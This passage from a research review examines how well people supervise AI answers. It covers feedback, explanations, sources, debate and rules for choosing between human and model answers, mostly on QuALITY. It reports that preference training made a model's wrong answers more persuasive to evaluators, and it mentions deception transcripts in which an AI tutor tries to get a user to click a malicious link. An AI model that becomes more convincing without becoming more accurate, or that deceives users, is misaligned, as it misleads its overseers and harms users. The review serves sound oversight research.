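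Even people with accurate rules often ignored them. The AI was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics, so someone who knew exactly which topics it got right would have scored 100 on the questions they handed over, but this group scored 53.4. The group with inaccurate rules scored four points lower overall than the untaught group, but the difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't clearly show that inaccurate rules did harm.

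The AI's failures followed such clear patterns because the researchers designed them to. They first examined a leading HotpotQA model of the time, but found only a few small groups of questions on which it tended to fail. If current models' errors are just as scattered, a short list of rules can't help people catch many of them. On QuALITY, the most promising rule might concern the type of question, since one participant in Bowman and colleagues' study found the assistant less reliable on questions of interpretation.

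### Do people change their minds after feedback?

People often don't visibly change their estimate of a model's overall accuracy after feedback, even though learning this sounds simpler than learning its weak topics. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

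The researchers compared these estimates with Bayesian updating. Suppose a person starts with a belief *p*₀ that carries as much weight as *S* previous answers. After the AI gets *r* answers right and *k* wrong, the belief should be

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + r}{S + r + k}$$

If someone starts at 70% and *S* is 10, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 64%. On average, people moved only about half as far as they should have, which here would leave them at 67%.

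That average combines two different kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the 7,200 estimates and found that 67.3% did not change after feedback. When people did change their estimate, they moved it about 95% as far as the Bayesian formula prescribes. The 95% figure excludes the estimates that did not change, so it doesn't prove that people are nearly ideal learners.

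People may learn something about a model and still leave their estimate unchanged. Late in a task, someone whose estimate is 70% should raise it by only one or two points after seeing another right answer, and may reasonably leave the slider alone. Tiredness or a preference for round numbers could also keep people from moving it. People were more likely to change their estimates after larger surprises, as we would expect if they often left small changes of mind unreported.

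Some people seem to have missed chances to learn how accurate the AI was. Those who never changed an estimate in all 30 trials finished the tasks about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although the two groups started about equally far off. Even the people who changed their estimates were still badly wrong after ten answers, so a short training session may not be enough.

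In the original analysis, people's decisions to let the AI answer depended mainly on their beliefs about its accuracy and less on their confidence in themselves. This is a reason to train people to judge the AI's accuracy as well as their own, although the experiment did not test such training.

### Does the learning survive without feedback?

People supervising a model on questions that nobody can yet answer won't learn whether each reply was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

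In the third experiment, the adviser was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it argued against the person's correct answer. People's confidence in these answers averaged 95%. The table shows how many people the adviser persuaded.

| Adviser's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
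| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people showed no sign of following the better adviser more, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, they clearly distinguished the two. The 67% who gave up a right answer lost a point, but trusting an adviser with a perfect record may have been reasonable.

Feedback protected people less when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, participants had little confidence on the last question, and 61% accepted the adviser's answer even after seeing it fail four times. In the second experiment, which used the same design without feedback, 89% accepted the adviser's answer. These participants did rate the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, but this didn't affect whether they followed it on the last question.

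Yaniv and Kleinberger, by contrast, found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback when the advice was a date. Jones and colleagues suggest that a wildly implausible date reveals an adviser's ignorance, whereas an adviser in conversation can explain away a weak answer. QuALITY readers have some protection because they can check the assistant's quotations against the text.

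None of these experiments delayed the feedback. A person who learns a week later that a reply was wrong would have to remember what the model said and how sure it seemed. Jones and colleagues add that the results of financial or career advice often depend on many other things, so a bad outcome may not show whether the advice was bad.

### What happens when the model changes?

When a model changes, what people learned about its reliability can harm their decisions. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. In one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for 20 trials, then 20% of the time for the last ten. That group's final choices were right 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five, and 32.8% in the last five.

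Their initial choices, made before seeing the advice, did not get noticeably worse, so the fall came from following bad advice. The partial recovery suggests that some people had begun to adjust. Only 8% of those Liu analysed individually returned to at least 90% of their earlier performance, but their earlier scores included help from a good adviser, so someone who correctly learned to ignore the new advice could still fall well short of that level.

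A smaller change could also lead people to misjudge answers if it altered the meaning of the model's confidence. Suppose a person learns the best cutoff for Li and Steyvers's overconfident AI and accepts only answers with confidence above about 75%. If the underconfident version replaces it without the person noticing, they will reject about 98% of the new AI's right answers. Their accuracy at judging its answers will fall from 97% to about 51%, even though both versions are equally accurate and their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well.

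People also carry expectations from one task to another. In Biswas and colleagues' original experiment, people whose final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was ten points higher started the next task with an estimate three or four points higher. Some carry-over is sensible, since a system that does well on one task may also do well on another. But a reader who has learned to trust an assistant to find quotations might at first trust it too much to interpret them.

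Retraining people after every change would take a long time for long documents. Li and Steyvers's participants saw about 25 wrong answers in a session that took a median of nine minutes. GPT-5-mini got 80.6% of Xu and colleagues' hard QuALITY questions right, so a reader would need about 130 questions to see 25 of its errors. At five minutes per question, that would take almost 11 hours, and it would take longer with a more accurate model.

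## Do explanations and arguments help people catch a model's mistakes?

In most experiments, explanations make people more willing to accept a model's answer, whether or not it is right. Evidence that people can check has worked better. Arguments for two competing answers have helped only people who couldn't read the source text.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Explanations might help people spot a model's wrong answers, because the reasons given for those answers should make less sense. In early studies, people scored higher with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI alone scored higher than people working with it. In a study of deceptive hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored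 87%.

When a model is much more accurate than the person it advises, almost anything that makes the person follow it more often will raise their score. Suppose the two disagree on 40 two-option questions, and the model is right on 30 of them. If an explanation makes the person accept an extra tenth of the model's answers, regardless of whether they are right, the person gains three questions and loses one. If the model is right on only 20 of the 40, the person gains two and loses two.

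Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered four-option law-school admission questions. The AI got 65% of the law-school questions right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. No program at the time could write reasonable explanations for the law-school questions, so one of the researchers condensed explanations from a test-preparation book. The book didn't defend the wrong options, so the researcher wrote arguments for those in the same concise style, which made the explanations for wrong answers look much like those for right ones.

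Teams that saw only the AI's confidence beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, and the two effects offset each other.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these errors taught them to rely on the AI less. This result is of little use to someone supervising a more capable model, who needs help with mistakes she wouldn't notice by herself.

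Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations helped. On the law-school questions, 63% of people who saw one version of the explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations written by a language model. Each of their 308 participants answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation by ChatGPT, some with three links to real, mostly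 accurate web pages, and some with both.

| What came with the answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average | Confidence (1–7) when Theta was right | Confidence (1–7) when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
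| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Even so, people who saw sources scored less than three percentage points above the 50% they would have got by always copying Theta.

When Theta was wrong, an explanation made people less accurate but more confident. Their confidence was nearly the same whether Theta was right or wrong, so it would have been almost useless for deciding which answers to check. This result would probably be better on ordinary questions, because the wrong answers to these questions were unusually tempting.

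Explanations would look much better with a more accurate model. If people responded in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would score 72% with explanations and 63% without. They would still catch fewer of the model's mistakes with explanations, but anyone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped.

Sources might have helped more if people had opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly more often than those who had sources but didn't open any (37% vs. 24%), though they were still usually wrong. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

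Contradictions within an explanation also put some people off, but most still accepted the wrong answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, but put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, the difference could partly reflect how tempting each wrong answer was.

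### Arguments for two answers, with the story available

Giving people a case for each of two answers can make explanations less one-sided. Debate, a proposal for supervising AI, does this by having two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges between them. Its supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend when an equally well-informed opponent can expose it.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple form of debate on QuALITY, with people in place of the AI systems. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, one writer wrote a short argument for the right answer and a second writer wrote one for a wrong answer, each with up to three excerpts as evidence. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 50 cents if it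 was wrong and 10 cents if it was right.

The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story. Depending on the condition, they had only the story, the story and both writers' excerpts, or the story, excerpts and arguments. The researchers report accuracy for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong option. Across these groups, judges were right on 63 to 70% of questions with the story alone, 72 to 74% with the excerpts, and 68 to 72% with the excerpts and arguments. The excerpts clearly helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

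Judges may have skipped much of the arguments. They took a median of 54 seconds with excerpts alone and 57 seconds with excerpts and arguments, though two arguments of the maximum length would take around 40 seconds to read. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* gave judges more time and added rebuttals. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. After seeing the rebuttals, judges with arguments were right on 78% of the questions they answered, compared with 81% for judges who saw only the story and excerpts. The difference was not significant. When the researchers changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75%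 sure, instead of 60%, both groups were right on 83% of the questions they answered.

After the incentives changed, judges without arguments gave about 8 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, while judges with arguments gave 7 or 8 fewer of each. If judges dropped the answers they were least sure of, those answers had been right about two thirds of the time without arguments but only half the time with them. Arguments may have given judges too much confidence in some weak answers. This is weak evidence because the questions may also have changed between rounds, but it fits the paper's finding that judges with arguments were more often confidently wrong under the original incentives.

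### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Debate looked much better when the judges could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters could read it, and most of them were members of New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They were right 84% of the time after hearing two opposing debaters and 74% after questioning a single adviser.

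The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is less certain than the p-value implies because the researchers introduced the single adviser several months into the experiment and the set of debaters changed during it. When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage, with judges scoring 78% after debates and 80% after questioning a single adviser.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive one. A program marked which quotations appeared in the story. The 21 human judges scored 88% with two debaters and 78% with a single adviser. People who saw only the question and its two options scored 60%, so they could again guess some of the answers from the wording alone.

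The table compares the four experiments. The accuracy figures for *Two-Turn Debate* leave out abstentions and come from the round with the original incentives.

| Experiment | Who argued | What judges saw | Limit | Accuracy with both sides' arguments | Comparison | Judges' calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | freelance writers | story, excerpts, arguments | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74%, story and excerpts | not reported |
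| *Two-Turn Debate* | freelance writers | story, excerpts, arguments, rebuttals | 5 minutes per judgment | 78% | 81%, story and excerpts | more confident errors with arguments |
| *Debate Helps* | mostly competitive debaters | arguments and quotations | small penalty for each extra round | 84% | 74%, one adviser | error of 11 points, against 17 with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | arguments and quotations | three rounds | 88% | 78%, one adviser | underconfident |

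Khan and colleagues conclude, partly from lower Brier scores, that judges were better calibrated with debate than with a single adviser. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A judge who is right 88% of the time and always says 88% has a Brier score of 0.11, while one who is right 78% of the time and always says 78% has a score of 0.17. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the lower Brier scores alone don't show that debate improved calibration.

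The judges' confidence helped to identify doubtful answers. In debates that judges read without taking part, they gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. If accuracy in these debates was close to the overall 88%, about 77% of the remaining answers were right, although the judges' confidence in each was below 75%. The confidence scale stopped at 95%, which may explain why these judges didn't show the overconfidence near certainty that appeared in *Debate Helps*.

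Accuracy after debates also rose, to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgments on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones. They leave open whether pooling mainly cancelled out the judges' mistakes or individual debaters' poor arguments.

### Why did the results differ?

Differences between the comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. In the two experiments where judges had the story, the comparison group already saw excerpts chosen by both sides, while in the two where the story was hidden, it saw only what a single adviser quoted. All four results make sense if people benefit mainly from seeing the best evidence for each answer and gain little from the arguments around it.

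The judges' mistakes support this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the wrong judgments involving a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In a survey, 81% of the judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also tried removing either the quotations or the arguments for a language-model judge, which did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Neither of the hidden-story experiments tested this on people.

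*Debate Helps* offers other explanations for the difference, including longer debates and the judges' freedom to ask questions. Later evidence counts against the second explanation, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or just read it. Extra time doesn't seem to be enough either, because arguments didn't help judges who had the story, even with five minutes and a round of rebuttals.

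The debaters' skill probably matters. In *Debate Helps*, the debater arguing for the right answer failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. GPT-4 quoted much less new material than human debaters did, which may be why judges did no better with its debates than with GPT-4 as a single adviser.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the case where nothing is hidden, but all of their judges were language models. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Criticism improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right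 solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. People may behave differently, but a lack of checking is a plausible explanation for the results on QuALITY, where judges had little time.

The single adviser is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary chat assistant, because researchers made it defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps*, human advisers with the wrong answer fooled judges in 40% of cases. Judges scored 74% overall, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was right. If they had behaved the same way with an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 85%, which is slightly better than with debate but worse than the 90% they would have scored by always copying the adviser.

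A QuALITY reader who has the story is more like the judges whom arguments didn't help. She might do better to ask the assistant for the strongest passage against the answer she favours, then find it in the story and read the text around it.

### Newer experiments with human judges

Recent work has not settled how much debate helps people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges answered before and after a debate. The QuALITY experiments with hidden stories mostly didn't need the first answer because judges started with no strong opinion. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and their highly confident judgments after the debate were more reliable than others.

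Accuracy also rose on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of transfer. Even after the main improvement, judges were wrong on more than 40% of the questions. A before-and-after difference also can't show whether people needed a debate or would have improved as much with the same evidence presented neutrally.

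*Confirmation bias* (2025) examines a more ordinary situation, in which people know that a model is usually, but not always, right. In one of its two studies, people researched GPT-4's claims online, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate them. The paper concludes that it is hard to give people in this situation meaningful help. One likely reason is that accepting every answer is already a good strategy. If a model is right 90% of the time, this strategy scores 90%, so any help has to change people's minds about the wrong answers without making them doubt too many of the right ones.

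### When a model becomes more convincing

A reader's experience with one model can make her overconfident about the next. In *Debate Helps*, judges with a single adviser chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong one, but only 60% of the time when a person did. A judge who had practised only on GPT-4 could have correctly learned that its bad advice was easy to spot, and then been badly misled by a human adviser.

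Training can cause a similar change in a model. In Wen and colleagues' QuALITY experiment, further training on human preferences barely improved the model's accuracy but raised the share of wrong answers that people approved by 24.1 percentage points. The 35 evaluators used almost all of their three minutes per answer for both versions of the model, but their overall error rate rose from 42.9% before the training to 58.5% after it, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

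Most of the evaluators (71%) made more mistakes on the later model, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Evaluators also marked more wrong answers as certainly right. These ratings are a rough measure of confidence, because the researchers discouraged people from choosing 50%, but they did so equally for both models.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and a reader approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she approves 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones. With enough feedback, she learns that two thirds of the answers she approves are right, and she states a calibrated 67% confidence in them.

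The developer then releases a version that is equally accurate but more convincing, and she now approves 65% of its wrong answers. Only 55% of the answers she approves are right, so her 67% is 12 points too high. She can't notice this without new feedback, because the answers she approves seem as sound to her as before.

New feedback could teach her to say 55%, which would make her calibrated again, but it wouldn't restore her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. She used to approve right answers twice as often as wrong ones, and now the difference is much smaller. To tell them apart as well as she did before, she would need a better way of checking the answers.

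*Debate Helps* recommends giving human judges calibration training and continuous feedback in any future system for training AI debaters. That feedback would have to come from the current version of the model.

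## Does adding people still improve on the model alone?

When a model is better at a task than the people using it, the team usually scores below the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

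| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. One group of researchers used the same interface for two tasks on which the AI alone was 73% accurate. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, better than the AI alone. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still worse than the AI alone.

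But people could produce this pattern without being any better at choosing. Suppose someone keeps 90% of their right answers when the AI is wrong and accepts half of its useful corrections. If their errors are independent, a person who scores 80% alone would score about 83% with an AI that scores 60%, which is better than either alone. If the person scores 60% and the AI 80%, the same habits produce 75%, five points below the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so matching a much better AI meant giving up their own answer most of the time.

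The average loss may depend on when researchers did the experiments. *Confirmation bias* points out that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering only generative AI, again found a loss. It used AI agents to find and read the studies. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI's performance.

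Most of the older experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis showed people the correct answers. On average, teams in those 10 studies did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (+0.12), and teams in the other studies did slightly worse (−0.17). The difference could be due to chance, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback.

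### Letting software choose between the person and the model

Xu and colleagues had people and GPT-5-mini answer separately, so people didn't have to weigh the model's advice. Software then chose one of the two answers based on the person's and the model's confidence. If inaccurate confidence and poor weighting are what hold teams back, this method should do well, because software can correct the confidence and apply a rule consistently.

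The researchers took questions from nine sources, including QuALITY's hard subset, graduate-level science and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. The researchers used its most common answer and averaged its stated confidence across the runs that gave that answer. At least three people also answered each question. After dropping one source on which the model scored 98%, the researchers used 634 questions to set up the software and 952 to test it.

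The test set included 180 QuALITY questions, on which majority votes scored 61.1% and the model 80.6%.

#### Recalibration

The researchers corrected both parties' confidence with isotonic regression. This method looks for the function *f* that best predicts whether an answer is right from its stated confidence *c*, on the condition that higher stated confidence never leads to a lower prediction:

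$$\min_f \sum_i \bigl(y_i - f(c_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } f(c) \le f(c') \text{ whenever } c \le c'$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The computer sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group is less accurate. The invented example below has ten answers at each confidence level.

| Stated confidence | Right | Corrected confidence |
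|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 65% |
| 80% | 6 of 10 | 65% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The answers at 80% were right less often than those at 70%, so the computer merges the two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy, 13 out of 20.

On the test questions, this correction cut the calibration error of the majority votes from 16 percentage points to 4, and the model's from 18 to 8. Matching the improvement in the human ratings would be a good result for any training programme, although the researchers apparently fitted one curve to all the tasks, so the ratings could still have been miscalibrated on QuALITY. The corrected human ratings were also not very informative, with a Brier score of 0.222, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% every time.

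#### Threshold rules

The software then applied one of three rules to each question.

| Rule | When it takes the people's answer |
|---|---|
| One threshold | the model's confidence is below *T* |
| Two thresholds | the model's confidence is below one threshold and the people's is above another |
| Threshold and comparison | the model's confidence is below *T* and no higher than the people's |

The researchers tried thresholds in steps of one percentage point and kept those that gave the highest accuracy on the setup questions, usually choosing them separately for each source.

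The best rules scored 69.3% on the 952 test questions, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a gain of four questions. Three of those were factual look-ups and one was a science question. On QuALITY, every rule scored the same as the model.

Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a gain this small. That is barely above the roughly 5% chance of getting a significant result on a standard test when there is no difference, so the study can't distinguish this gain from no gain. It probably didn't miss a large gain, though, because the software kept the model's answer on 93 to 99% of the questions.

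### Why did better calibration help so little?

The model made few errors that people could correct. Across all tasks, the majority vote was right and the model wrong on 85 questions, or 8.9%. Neither was right on another 211, so no rule for choosing between them could have helped on those. The published percentages imply the following counts for QuALITY.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
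| Majority vote right | 94 | 16 |
| Majority vote wrong | 51 | 19 |

Choosing the right answer whenever either the people or the model had it would have raised the score from the model's 145 right answers to 161, or 89.4%. But when only one of them was right, it was the model about three times out of four. A rule could take the people's answer on three quarters of the 16 questions where only they were right, and on just a quarter of the 51 where only the model was, and still gain 12 right answers but lose about 13 compared with the model alone.

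The model's confidence was also a poor guide to where people could help. The table shows its average corrected confidence across all tasks.

| Who was right | Questions | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the model | 266 | 77% |
| Only the people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The model was least confident on questions that people also got wrong. Its confidence is therefore a better guide to whether it is right than to whether a person would do better. The two-threshold rule used the people's answer on only 9 of the 85 questions that they got right and the model got wrong. Even the best single threshold, chosen afterwards using the test answers, would have scored only 69.5%, and Xu and colleagues report that adding people's confidence did not raise this limit.

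The type of question might be a better clue to whether to trust the person or the model, since they tended to miss different kinds. On QuALITY, people did relatively well on questions they could answer from an intuitive reading, and the model did better at retrieving details, such as exact durations, from long passages. These patterns come from a handful of questions that the researchers examined afterwards, so they would need to be tested on new ones.

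Accuracy had the most room to improve on the transcripts of possible deception. On SHADE-Arena, one of these sets, perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 57.8% to 79.7%, but the rules didn't raise it at all. The model's confidence on the three deception sets had an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, and recalibration can't fix that.

### Two ways of helping people with doubtful questions

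Xu and colleagues also tried giving people help on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into parts, answered them, and asked the person about any part on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then assembled the final answer. The table shows the average accuracy of individual responses.

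| | People alone | With two likeliest answers | With question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

The model alone scored 37.7%, so people who saw its two answers did about as well as it did. They improved by 17 points when the model was right (p = 0.006) and by 5 points when it was wrong (p = 0.21).

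Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model's own answer was wrong. But they did no worse on these questions than people without help, who were wrong about 80% of the time. The suggestions didn't help people catch the model's errors, but the study doesn't show that they led people to make more errors overall.

#### The 25-point gain on QuALITY

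Splitting questions into parts raised majority-vote accuracy on QuALITY from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the test subset contained only 16 QuALITY questions, so the gain is from 6 right answers to 10. Even if no question went from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

People also contributed very little to this result. The model split the 30 QuALITY questions in the full subset into about 208 parts and flagged only one (0.5%) for human help. Participants could change its other answers, so they may have contributed a little more. But the model alone also got 10 of the 16 right, and the two sets of right answers had eight questions in common, so the result looks much like asking the same model again in a different way.

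Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts helped by directing attention to the relevant passages. That may be true of the model, but we can learn little from it about human judgment.

People contributed much more on the factual look-ups, where they handled nearly half of the parts. Accuracy there rose from 45% to 55%, a gain of only two questions out of 20. The model alone scored 30%. On the 17 deception questions, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, a gardening tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, but the model divided the task into questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

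### Fact-checking, where people did help

Jain and colleagues used a similar threshold rule with more success. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. A fact-checking model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgments that matched the most common one. People checked the sentences separately and could also search the web.

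| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with people deciding when its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the model's evidence | 91.3% |

The gain from handing a share *s* of the questions to people depends on their accuracy on those questions, *h*, and the model's accuracy on the same questions, *m*:

$$\text{gain} = s\,(h - m)$$

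People decided 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. They got 71.3% of these right and the model got 60.5%, which gives a gain of 1.6 points over all sentences. On QuALITY, the majority vote scored 37.5% on the 16 test questions in the low-confidence subset and the model scored 62.5%, so giving these questions to people would have lowered the score on all 180 questions by 2.2 points.

A model's low confidence is therefore a good reason to ask a person only if the person does better than the model on those questions. The fact-checkers could look for new evidence, which may be why their accuracy fell less than the model's on doubtful sentences. But a QuALITY reader works from the same story as the model and usually reads less of it.

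The gain in the third row is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. But a range of other thresholds also give better results than the model alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing 62%.

#### What to show people

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using different people for each. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individuals scored 69.3% without help and 73.3% when shown the model's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Only this kind of help clearly improved scores.

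When people saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did not fall when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the model was right but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between sources and explanations.

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice. The people who saw the evidence worked later, and many could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a final round, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. The evidence no longer helped these practised people, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. The threshold rule still worked with unassisted people, with 90.3% accuracy.

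### What combining does to calibration

A team's answer can be badly calibrated even when the person and the model are each well calibrated. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analyse systems that merge the person's answer with the model's probabilities and systems that delegate each question to either the person or the model.

They assume that the person contributes only an answer to the merged result, because people's stated confidence is often unreliable. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, merging this way loses some of what the person knew. Suppose a reader is right 90% of the time when she has found the relevant passage and 40% of the time when she hasn't, and each happens equally often. Software that receives only her answers will treat all of them as 65% reliable. It will give them too little weight when she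 has found the passage and too much when she hasn't. An accurate confidence rating would preserve this distinction, which is a good argument for collecting one.

The merged result can also get worse as the model becomes better calibrated. The formula that Nalisnick and colleagues examine treats the person's answer as independent evidence, so it double counts any information that the person and the model both rely on. They tested this on photographs by adjusting a network's confidence and then merging its probabilities with people's answers. The best-calibrated version of the network never gave the best merged result. Better calibration did improve the merged result in a simulation of skin diagnosis, where the model saw only the image and the simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location. A QuALITY reader and a model read the same text, so they are closer to the photograph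 example.

Simple averaging, which the paper doesn't analyse, has the opposite problem. It gives a result that is too cautious when the person and the model have independent evidence.

Delegation avoids these problems because each answer keeps the calibration of the person or model that gave it, but deciding which of them should answer is difficult. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the software making this decision must identify the questions on which the person is better. This gets harder as the person's knowledge becomes more detailed, and it can become impossible if that knowledge depends on information the software doesn't have. For instance, software can't determine from a question and a story whether a particular reader happened to open the right page.

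### How much is left for people to correct?

GPT-5-mini correctly answered 252 (84%) of the 300 hard QuALITY questions in Xu and colleagues' full set, and 80.6% of the 180 test questions. QuALITY has been public since 2021, so the model may have seen some of the questions in training. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and current leading models are much stronger.

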